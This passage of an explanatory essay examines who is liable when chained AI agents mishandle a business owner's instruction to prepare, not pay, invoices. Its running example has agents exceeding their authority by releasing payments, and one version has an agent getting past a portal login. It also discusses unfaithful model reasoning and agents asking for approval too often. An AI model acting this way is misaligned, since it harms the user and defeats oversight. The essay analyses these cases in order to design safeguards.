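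Such a term can't bind the supplier, which never agreed to it, so the supplier can still sue X, Y or Z. However, an indemnity clause can make the owner repay X whatever X has to pay the supplier, so she could end up paying for the break-in even if the supplier could never have won a case against her directly. Such terms might not cover the agents at the end of the chain. Even though A and B exchanged messages through a common protocol, X and Y may never have agreed on who would pay if something went wrong.

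Several of the proposals would restrict these clauses. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer of a frontier model. Under the AI LEAD Act, a clause that unreasonably limits a developer's liability would be unenforceable against deployers and users. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes similar limits in a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn. The draft would also make developers and deployers jointly liable where both contributed to the harm.

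The European directive already forbids contracts that limit a company's liability to the injured person, but it lets companies agree among themselves how to share that liability. For example, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to claim against that firm if the software is defective. This division seems sensible because X and Y can negotiate about risks they both understand, whereas the owner usually has to accept X's terms or do without the assistant.

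### Who gains and loses

| Who pays | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The companies, which can sell agents more cheaply | Small firms that can't see how agents brief one another |
| The deployer | Outsiders such as the supplier, who get a defendant they can find | Businesses that put agents to work without knowing which others will join |
| The orchestrator's developer | Users, who know whom to sue | X, and new companies whose agents X no longer dares to use |
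| An insurer | Victims, who may get paid sooner | Careful customers, if their premiums also cover careless ones |

If users bear the losses, X has little financial reason to improve A's briefs. Using the invented figures from the earlier negligence example, a lost limit costs about $39 per job on average. If A handles 100,000 such jobs a year, its users lose about $3.9 million in roughly 195 false payments. Attaching each owner's message to the briefs might prevent most of that loss, but X would pay for the change and its users would get the benefit. Competition would solve this only if buyers could tell which assistants brief others well, and they mostly can't. Users should still bear the loss in some cases, such as when they give an agent far more access than it needs and ignore a clear warning.

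Deployers are better placed than ordinary users to restrict what an agent can access. A company that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts can cap spending from those accounts, no matter who built the agent. It has much less control over combinations of agents that form after the job has started.

One of Srinivasan's proposals is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The alternatives Srinivasan lists are joint and several liability and liability in proportion to fault. Under the presumption, the owner could sue X without first reconstructing the chain, and X would have a reason to fix the first handoff, where most of the losses in MasDrift occurred. X could rebut the presumption by showing that A had passed on the owner's limit intact.

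The proposal needs to define orchestration more clearly, though, because B orchestrated C just as A orchestrated B. If the presumption applied to both X and Y, the owner would have two defendants blaming each other. Applying it only to the company whose agent took the user's request would be simpler. That company would probably let A hire only agents whose makers promise to repay it for the agents' mistakes. Users would be safer, but a small company with a good agent and little money might lose work.

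An insurer could pay the owner without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. It might also charge less for chains that keep the user's limit attached, much as home insurers give discounts for locks. But insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 a year, and the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. If all the firms' agents share a model, and a single flaw in it has a 1% chance each year of affecting every firm at once, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

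An insurer that pays the owner would normally take over her right to sue, which the European directive also allows for the losses it covers. Insurance would get the owner her money sooner, but the insurer would still need a rule on whether X, Y or Z should reimburse it.

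## What signed permissions and logs can prove about the user's intent

An insurer that has paid the owner and wants to recover the money from X, Y or Z needs evidence of what happened at each handoff. So does a court deciding whether the owner allowed the payment. The evidence could come from permissions that she signs and the agents pass along, or from logs that the companies keep while their agents work. Four matters may be in dispute, and a record that settles one may not settle the others.

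| In dispute | In version one of the invoice job | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | C's software sent the payment orders | A credential that identifies C |
| On whose permission | The owner let A prepare payments but not make them | A signed permission that links C back to her |
| On what instruction | B told C to clear the invoices | Her message and both briefs |
| With what meaning | By "ready" she meant checked and waiting for her approval | Nothing directly, though her message and past habits help |

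Many companies can't reliably get beyond the first row. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey from the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment. To the bank, C's payment orders look like requests with a valid credential but no trail to a human. Surapani and colleagues consider such requests more dangerous than those with no credential, because they look legitimate.

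### How a user gives an agent limited permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that would give the bank more information. It extends the systems behind the "sign in with Google" button, including OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, to cover AI agents. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to her account at another, so that a calendar app can read her airline itinerary, for example. OpenID Connect lets an identity provider such as Google confirm who she is.

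1. The user logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a small signed file that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and known limits.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to cancel it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a bank or website, which checks them before letting it in.

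A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. If someone changes the signed text, the check fails.

South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the owner's instructions into structured rules that the bank's computer can apply, and that she then review those rules. They trust rules about resources, such as which folders or accounts an agent may open, more than rules about tasks, because a task such as "draft a financial report" is hard to define. They concede that users may miss errors in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

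In one example of a chain, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its own structured reading of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the project-management agent approves it. The choice of approver matters a good deal because the user would notice if that reading included permission to pay her bills, but the project-management agent would compare it with its own understanding of her request, which may already be wrong.

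### One permission on its way from A to C

When A delegates to B, it has to pass on some of its permission. Under MasDrift's principle, which engineers call attenuation, delegation may narrow a permission but not widen it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes one way to enforce this. Each delegating agent signs a new token for the next. Whoever receives a request checks the tokens from last to first, confirming at every hop that the signature is genuine, that the permission did not grow and that nobody has revoked it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a cap on the number of hops. An agent with a cap of zero can't delegate.

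In the invoice chain, the tokens might look like this.

| Token | What it permits | Further hops |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to A | Read all invoices and records, look up suppliers, draft payments | 2 |
| A to B | Read the overdue invoices and their records, look up those suppliers, draft payments | 1 |
| B to C | Read the incomplete invoices, look up those suppliers, draft payments | 0 |

None of the tokens permits C to release a payment. Suppose B still tells C in its brief to clear the invoices, and C sends the bank a payment order with its token attached. The bank traces the tokens back to the owner, finds that she never gave anyone permission to release money, and refuses. Like the check against the user's own message in MasDrift, this protects her even if both briefs are bad.

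However, it works only if the bank checks the tokens and C has no other way to pay. In the running example, C already has access to the firm's account, so it could pay without presenting the token. Most services also couldn't check the tokens. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace permission back to the person who started the chain. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If B's token permits it to "settle" invoices and C's permits it to "clear" them, software can't determine whether C's permission is narrower than B's.

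Recording which agents acted for a user is easier than narrowing the permission they pass along. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an existing OAuth extension can list everyone who acted for the user, but it doesn't reduce the permission at each hop. A bank could therefore receive a perfect list of agents A, B and C along with a permission that was far too broad from the start.

Narrowing also doesn't track money already spent, a problem that *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses. Suppose the owner lets A spend up to $500 on fees for replacement documents, and A lets B and another agent spend up to $500 each. Neither has more permission than A had, but together they can spend $1,000 unless someone keeps a running balance.

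In version two, the tokens would be useful mainly as evidence, because C bypassed the portal's login and the portal therefore never checked C's permissions. The owner could use the tokens to show that she had permitted agents to look up suppliers, and her lawyer and the supplier's could argue about whether "look up" covers a portal that requires a login. In version three, the tokens would add no evidence about what the owner suspected.

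According to Surapani and colleagues, a signature can prove that the holder of a particular key approved a permission, but not that a human understood and intended the specific act that followed. A model chose that act by a process that leaves no cryptographic trace, so they conclude that more cryptography won't provide the missing proof. Instead, someone must either ask the human about consequential acts or prove formally that those acts fall within the human's instruction.

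### Payment mandates

Payment companies are trying to record more of what the user wanted. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly so that merchants can tell whether an agent's request reflects the user's true intent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure login standards. The protocol mainly relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised.

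Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present can approve the final purchase, including the products, the amount and where the money goes. If she will be away, the agent drafts a statement of what she wants and she signs it. A sample statement from an earlier version of AP2 contains the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", an expiry time and a requirement that the shoes be refundable. It names no merchant or product. A computer can check the expiry time and the refund terms, but it can't check whether the shoes are cool or whether they are in her size, which the sample doesn't include.

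In version 0.2 of AP2, according to the payments company Eco, the user signs an "open" mandate that sets the limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for the actual purchase. The parties to the sale compare the two. Before signing, the user must give informed consent on a screen that AP2 calls the Trusted Surface. This arrangement is a clear improvement on a bare credential, but it protects only the wishes that the user or her agent put in a form that can be checked.

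The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record that links a consumer's identity, what she authorised and what the agent did, so that everyone in a dispute can consult the same evidence. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

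The invoice owner would do best to sign for the exact payments. A would show her every payee and amount in the batch, and the bank would pay nothing without her signature. That would prevent version one as it happened. But if she overlooked the false invoice, she would sign for that too. The record would show only that she approved a payment to the fraudster's account, and the bank could use her signature against her even though she meant to pay a supplier she knew.

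### Signing a list of requirements

A mandate covers one purchase. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on requirements in general. It used invented tasks about computer access, finance approvals and new vendors, each with two mandatory requirements mixed in with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft. An orchestrator read the request and wrote a handoff for two workers and a "merger", which made the final decision.

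In one arrangement, the handoff was a structured list. In another, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a rule a computer could test. Ordinary code then signed the list and tested the merger's decision against every rule. If the decision failed, the merger got one chance to fix it, and after a second failure the system took no action. Without an attacker, the results were mixed.

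| Model | Broke a requirement, structured list | Broke a requirement, signed list | Met every requirement, structured list | Met every requirement, signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

Signed lists helped Qwen3-8B a great deal, but mostly by making the system refuse. It didn't get more tasks right. The signature itself didn't help, because violations occurred in 14.6% of runs with both signed and unsigned lists containing the same tests. For the other two models, signed lists did slightly worse, by three tasks out of 36 in each case. That difference could be chance, but the fall in completed work was larger. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator failed to produce a usable list in eight of the 36 tasks.

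The trouble arose before signing, when the orchestrator often turned preferences into obligations in its lists, and the code then enforced the mistake. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B's team a correct list instead, it broke no requirements and met all of them in 60.4% of runs. A signature shows that nobody altered the list after the orchestrator wrote it, but not that the orchestrator understood the user. If A wrongly recorded the owner's request as "clear all overdue invoices by Friday", the signature would make that error look official.

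The word-for-word quotations let a reader compare "get them ready" with a rule that requires payment. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested a check that refuses to sign a list if an obligation in the request has no matching entry. Without an attacker, it cut violations to between zero and 2.8%, but it refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B and 11.1% and 22.2% with the other two models. Only four of Qwen3-8B's 22 refusals stopped a task that would otherwise have come out right. The check looked for words that signal an obligation, and its designers wrote the word lists for sentences much like those in the test. A check that looked only for "must", "required", "only" and "never" would miss "pay nothing before I approve".

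All three models are small and the tasks were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. But the limit on what a signature proves applies to any model. The most promising remedy is to show the user the list and have her confirm it before anyone signs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

### Finding the decisive mistake in a log

If no signed permission stopped the harm, investigators have to work from the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model could do this for them. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer difficult factual questions. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

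Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Where there are several, they choose the earliest:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ turns failure into success}\,\}$$

The "responsible agent" is the one that acted at step $t^*$. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing.

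Later work has improved on this considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the final wrong answer and traces backward which step used information from which. It shortlists at most four suspect steps and asks a model whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves the logs instead. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read, and in at least 21% of those cases a developer can't reliably find the cause from such a log. The paper's new collection, TraceElephant, records both for 220 new failures and lets investigators rerun the system.

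| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | Best original method | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 from automatically generated systems | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, 220 with full records | An agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | The same, testing its suspicions | 66.7% | 33.3% |

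The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the investigating model was given the correct answer to the task in the TraceElephant rows, while Liao and colleagues never supplied it. Without the answer, the TraceElephant agent that searched the record found the right step in 26.1% of cases. Still, the best methods now identify the right agent roughly two times in three and the right step at most half the time. That can help an engineer decide where to start looking, but a court could hardly rely on it to decide who pays.

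### Why the "responsible agent" may not be the liable party

Better accuracy wouldn't turn these results into legal findings. *DCFA* (2026), another method of this kind, looks for the decisive error because it is the most practical point to repair, but that point may not belong to the company that behaved worst.

Under the definition in Who&When, A is responsible for the false payment in version one if A left out the owner's limit, because that mistake came first and correcting it would have made the task succeed. TraceElephant instead assigns responsibility to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the error and missed it. If Z had built C to check for authorisation before paying, C would be responsible under this rule, even with the same log.

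The definition in Who&When also assumes that once someone corrects a mistake, the later agents act correctly. But B might have dropped the limit even if A had passed it on. A court asking whether A's omission caused the loss would want to know what B would have done. Most of the methods don't test this, because they ask a model to imagine the correction. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes its model's verdict as an approximation of the real test.

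*ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, rather than a single culprit, which fits version one better. But even a complete list of faulty agents leaves out the people, so it can't show whether X had tested its handoffs, whether Z had heard complaints about C, or what the owner had agreed to in X's terms. Such a list also depends on someone having noticed a failure. If the job was to clear the invoices, a benchmark might well record version one as a success.

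### What an agent's stated reasoning shows

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log of that reasoning seems to show the agent's motives. Suppose C wrote, "The brief says to clear these, so the owner must have approved them." Z would want to present that sentence in court.

The reasoning C logged before it paid is weak evidence of why it paid. A model learns to produce text that reads like reasoning, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the process that led to the act. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models' own answers shifted toward the first option, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Current models reason at much greater length before they answer than those older models did, but longer reasoning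 isn't necessarily more accurate about what produced the answer. An explanation that C gives after the event is even weaker evidence, because C would be constructing it from the log like any other reader.

Rerunning C with a changed brief, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention, would give better evidence. An investigator could add the words "not yet approved" and see whether C still pays. If it does, its belief that the owner had approved probably wasn't why it paid. One rerun would be weak evidence, since a model may act differently each time on the same input, but fifty would be informative. Z would need to have kept C's exact inputs and the version of the model C ran on.

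The written reasoning is better evidence of what information was available to an agent. If C wrote that an account number didn't match the firm's records, the mismatch was visible to C, and Z could have built a monitor to catch it. A sentence such as "the login blocks me, so I will try another way" deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because writing it gave the model less advantage.

### The case for mandatory traceability

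Companies have reasons both for and against keeping good records. A log helps X if B dropped the limit and hurts X if A did, and X has to decide what to keep before it knows which one dropped it. The owner can't negotiate about record-keeping with Y and Z because she doesn't know they exist, which is the strongest argument for making the records compulsory.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that others can trace what happened. Surapani and colleagues caution that the high-risk category is narrower than people often assume. It covers certain uses in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and usually excludes narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. An assistant that checks invoices would probably fall outside it. The Act requires traceability but lets companies decide how to achieve it, so it doesn't prescribe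 signed tokens or any other method described in this section.

Privacy is the most serious objection. A complete log may contain the user's whole request, personal data the agents looked up and the permissions they held, so it is a valuable target for thieves. Signed permissions also create a privacy risk. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every login could track which services a person's agents use and build a profile of her. Verifiable Intent is meant to limit the privacy risk by showing each party only the part of the record it needs.

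Companies will also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as the standing instructions they have written for their agents. This objection matters because the same material helps investigators. In TraceElephant, removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system cut the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 17%. Courts often let only lawyers and experts see trade secrets, and they could do the same here, which would protect a company from its competitors without letting it withhold the evidence.

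Storage seems the weakest objection, at least for short chains. If a job takes 150 steps with 80 kilobytes of text each, a company that handles 100,000 such jobs a year would produce about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Surapani and colleagues are more concerned about searching such records and matching them across companies with different formats and clocks. Jobs with thousands of sub-agents would also produce far more text. The researchers mention keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

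A modest rule would provide much of the benefit. It could require any company whose agent moves money, deletes data or enters someone else's system to keep the instructions its agent received, the briefs it sent, the permission it used and a record of what it did. The sender and recipient of each brief would then both have a copy. Even if Y kept nothing, X would have A's brief to B, and Z would have B's brief to C. An investigator could compare both briefs with the owner's message and see where her limit disappeared. If the copies of a brief differed, that would suggest somebody had altered one.

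This rule would help much less in version three. The owner's message alone can't show what she suspected, so the evidence would have to come from her earlier conversations with A. Requiring X to keep every conversation in case of a later dispute would be far more intrusive than requiring it to keep the instructions for a single payment, and most of the people whose conversations X stored would have done nothing wrong.

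## Whose instructions agents are told to follow, and when they must ask

Logs mostly help investigators after the money is gone. AI companies also try to prevent harm earlier, by training their models to rank the instructions they receive and to stop and ask before certain acts. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, published in January 2026, serves a similar purpose. Neither document is law, though a court might treat either as evidence of what a careful company does.

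### The order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, then users', and finally guidelines, which context can override without anyone mentioning them. When instructions conflict, the model follows the higher-level one, or the later one if they are at the same level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found this order fundamentally unchanged.

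Anthropic's constitution names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's three kinds of "principal", whom Claude should trust in roughly that order. An operator is a company that builds a product on Claude; OpenAI's equivalent term is "developer". Company X would be an operator if agent A ran on Claude. The ranking isn't strict, because an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Anthropic relies more on character and judgment, while OpenAI relies more on rules. Mowshowitz thinks this difference has grown.

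The order of authority is also meant to guide agents when nobody has given a clear instruction. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* applies it to the details an agent has to fill in for itself. The 2026 revision calls this being faithful to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a model that helps a user compare job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user that it is doing so and lets the user correct it.

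OpenAI also limits how far a model may go in working out what somebody wants. A model can help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, even if A reasonably predicts that the invoice owner will approve nearly all of the bills, it still has to wait for her to approve them.

### Instructions that come from another agent

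In the Model Spec, an instruction's authority depends largely on whether the software around the model labels the message as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. If C's report reaches B as tool output, B should treat it as information, even if the report contains an order.

B's brief to C, by contrast, may well arrive as a user message, and C would then give it a user's authority. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can't determine whether there is an end user apart from the developer in products that other companies build. Company Z could instead pass briefs to C as quoted text and tell C which parts to act on. Z therefore decides how much authority other companies' agents have over C when it chooses how to format their briefs.

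Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a party's role determines whether it is an operator or a user, so another AI agent can be either. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user and treats what they send back as information rather than instructions. An agent outside those roles, such as one negotiating for the other side, has no authority to give Claude orders.

The constitution also covers approvals relayed by agents that lack the power to give them. Claude should treat such a message as a report that somebody gave approval. Authority to approve can't grow as it passes down a chain. Suppose B wrote to C, "The owner has approved these." Under Anthropic's rule, C would check that claim against other evidence before making a payment it couldn't reverse.

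According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Model Spec adds that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating. If A isn't allowed to pay the bills, this plainly forbids it from getting around that limit by having B pay them. The rule applies less clearly if A forgets to tell B about the limit. The 2025 version went further and required an agent that delegates to ensure that its sub-agents, and theirs in turn, work within the same scope and obey requests to stop. But A can't inspect another company's agent, so it can tell B the owner's limit but can't ensure that B keeps to it.

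### Scope, and when to stop

The 2025 Model Spec defines a scope as an understanding between user and agent about which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in structured fields, such as permitted tools, maximum cost and an end time. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current Spec in which a model planning a business trip to London first proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings. Once the user agrees, the model may not exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve her interests.

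The 2025 version also prohibited hacking, deception and creating sub-agents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorised them. C should therefore have stopped at the portal's login in version two, since nobody had authorised it to break in. Creating sub-agents is easier to authorise, because company X can do so in A's standing instructions. The rule would have made somebody accountable for the decision to delegate, but it wouldn't have ensured that the owner knew B and C would handle her invoices.

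Her phrase in version three, "I don't need to know how", wouldn't have authorised a break-in either. Clubic describes another example, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for a waiver. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

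OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, which Mowshowitz regrets. Users can explicitly override user-level rules. This is reasonable when the user is a person who understands the risk, but in a chain the "user" may be another agent. If B's brief arrives in C's user slot and includes "don't stop to check", C might treat that as a valid waiver, although the owner had asked for the opposite. The change therefore seems riskier when agents instruct one another than in an ordinary chatbot, where it may matter little.

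### The invoice job under both sets of rules

The rules differ most over what happens if B claims that the owner has already approved.

| In version one | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The owner tells A to pay nothing yet | A user's instruction, which A should follow | The same |
| A briefs B | A may not use B to get around the limit | A should brief B clearly and make approvals easy to check |
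| B tells C to clear the invoices | Has a user's authority if it arrives in the user's slot | Has a user's authority if B is in the user's role |
| B adds that the owner approved | No separate rule for relayed approvals in the 2025 version | A report of approval, which C should check |
| C is about to pay | Should ask if the intent is unclear and a mistake would be costly | Should pause before an act that is hard to undo |

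Both sets of rules would have prevented the false payment if A had followed them and B had kept the limit in its own brief. They help much less once the limit has been left out, because if C asks what "clear" means, the question goes to B, whose own brief may also lack the limit. Unless somebody passes the question back to the owner, C learns nothing new about what she wants.

C might still have caught the fraud. Clubic mentions a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next. Under this rule, C would hold the false invoice if it listed a new account. It would still pay the genuine suppliers before the owner had approved, so her instruction would have failed even though she avoided the loss.

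A model might not follow the rules its developer wrote. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully reflect its revised guidelines. In the MasDrift tests, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's limit more often than any other model, months after OpenAI had published the rule that sub-agents must work within the same scope.

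### Accountability in a long chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for delegation among people and AI agents that covers the whole chain rather than one model's conduct. It reports no experiments. In its account, delegating means transferring authority and responsibility along with the work, and current systems mostly transfer only the work.

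One of the paper's main ideas comes from research on human organisations. People who accept someone's authority develop a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders they carry out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a model's zone covers whatever doesn't trigger its safety training or standing instructions. "Clear the overdue invoices" is ordinary bookkeeping, so C has no obvious reason to question it. In a longer chain, each agent can pass on a slightly wrong instruction because it looks harmless.

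They would have agents notice when a permitted request is unclear enough to challenge or take to a human. Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests this can work, since executors rarely acted on a damaged handoff once they were told to check for authorisation. But those executors had something specific to check. An agent that questioned every vague request would hardly finish anything, and C would first have to recognise that "clear" was vague.

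Distance from the user also creates what Tomašev and colleagues call an *accountability vacuum*. They think it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a user to audit an agent several handoffs away. Their usual solution is a chain of contracts in which no agent can excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's work causes A a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C. This resembles the law on human subagents, except that the parties would agree to it in advance.

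For the most serious cases they add *liability firebreaks*, named after the gaps that stop a forest fire from spreading. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Irreversible acts, such as sending money or deleting a database, would need stricter firebreaks than drafting an email. In the invoice chain, A might reach a firebreak before letting other agents use the firm's bank account.

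### Who stands behind the agent

Since A owns nothing, company X must agree to accept the liability before A makes the promise. X also has to be able to pay. If X has little money, the owner will know who owes her $20,000 but may still not be paid.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent post a bond before starting a delegated task. The money would be held in escrow, where neither the agent nor the delegator can spend it. The delegator could challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching bond, and if software couldn't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would.

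Bonds large enough to cover the worst loss would be expensive. Suppose C handles 100,000 jobs a year and company Z posts $20,000 for each, held in escrow for 30 days. About 8,200 bonds would be outstanding at any time, tying up roughly $164 million. On the invented figures used earlier, expected losses are only $3.9 million a year. Insurance or a guarantee from a large company would cost much less. A smaller bond would be affordable and still give Z a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't repay the owner in full.

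The deadline for disputes matters too. If A tells her that the invoices are "ready", she may not find the false payment for weeks, and Z might have its bond back by then. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation score even when an error emerges after the deadline. This would warn later customers but would not return her money.

The choice at a firebreak also gives X an incentive to ask too often. X saves money by asking whenever a request costs it less than the liability it would otherwise carry, and a request costs X almost nothing because X doesn't pay for the owner's time. Suppose reading a request costs the owner $2 of her time. Asking makes sense when it avoids an expected loss of $39, but X would also ask when the expected loss was only 50 cents. X would then save 50 cents by using $2 of the owner's time, and if she said yes, the risk might become hers as well.

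A firebreak would work better if X lost something by asking, or if her approval released X only from responsibility for risks that A had explained to her. Otherwise she could become what researchers call a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control who takes the blame and so protects a company, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to chains merely to absorb liability, but their second option could easily have that effect.

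### How many requests a person can read

Like South and colleagues, OpenAI and the DeepMind researchers recognise that people stop reading requests that come too often. In its 2025 text, OpenAI warned particularly against asking about trivial actions. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind compare the problem to alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms because so many are false.

The effect can be large even if habits don't change. Suppose the owner has ten minutes a day for approvals and needs two minutes to check one properly. She can check every request if she gets five a day, but only one in ten if she gets fifty. If the false invoice is equally likely to be in any of the fifty, she has at most a 10% chance of checking it properly. Each of the 45 additional requests might still have seemed prudent to the agent that sent it.

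Tomašev and colleagues would let routine, reversible work go ahead but require more of the human when an act is uncertain or serious, such as giving a reason for approving it. They also want mandatory minimum checks for financial transactions, since agents that compete on price and speed may otherwise skip them. This seems right for the invoice job, but it depends on the system ranking risks well. An agent that doesn't notice the changed bank account will treat the false invoice as routine.

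An agent can also reduce the burden by working on something else while it waits. Anthropic's constitution encourages this and asks Claude to look for reversible options before stopping altogether. C could prepare every payment and release none, leaving the owner with a single batch to review, as she had originally asked.

### What governments ask of deployers

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) identifies Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as the only formal government framework specifically for agentic AI. Singapore released it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026. The framework describes agentic systems as ones that use agents to plan across several steps toward an objective, but acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Raji and Bashir found no equivalent from the European Union or the United States, where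 more general AI and privacy laws still apply.

The Singapore framework is voluntary. It recommends that companies limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, name the people responsible for it, and decide which acts need a human's approval, such as irreversible ones. They should also check whether human oversight works in practice, which is a better test than whether someone clicked a button. If company X followed the framework, it would have to decide who may approve the payments and what that person must see, but the framework couldn't make Y and Z do the same.

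The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules depend more on what an AI system is used for than on how it delegates. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, so in Europe the owner's firm could be a deployer. For high-risk uses, providers must design systems that people can oversee, and must tell deployers how to use them. Deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation.

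The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most high-risk duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Even if the invoice assistant counted as high-risk, the owner's firm could oversee A using the instructions that came with it, but would have none for B or C.

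American work has concentrated on identity. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software agents and control what they are authorised to do. It also announced a wider initiative on standards for agents. In the paper, NIST asked for comments on a possible demonstration project but imposed no duties on deployers. Reliable identification would help a bank tell C from an impostor, but it wouldn't show what the owner had agreed to.

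### Intent or a formal approval

Supporters of approval points can argue that these checks preserve the user's intent better than anything else in the chain. Without one, C has only its brief and the records to work from. An approval lets the owner add information after the agents have found facts she didn't have when she wrote her request. If she didn't think about bank details on Monday, she can consider them on Wednesday, when A shows her that an account has changed. Asking also keeps an agent from substituting its guess for her decision, which would matter even if the guess were usually right.

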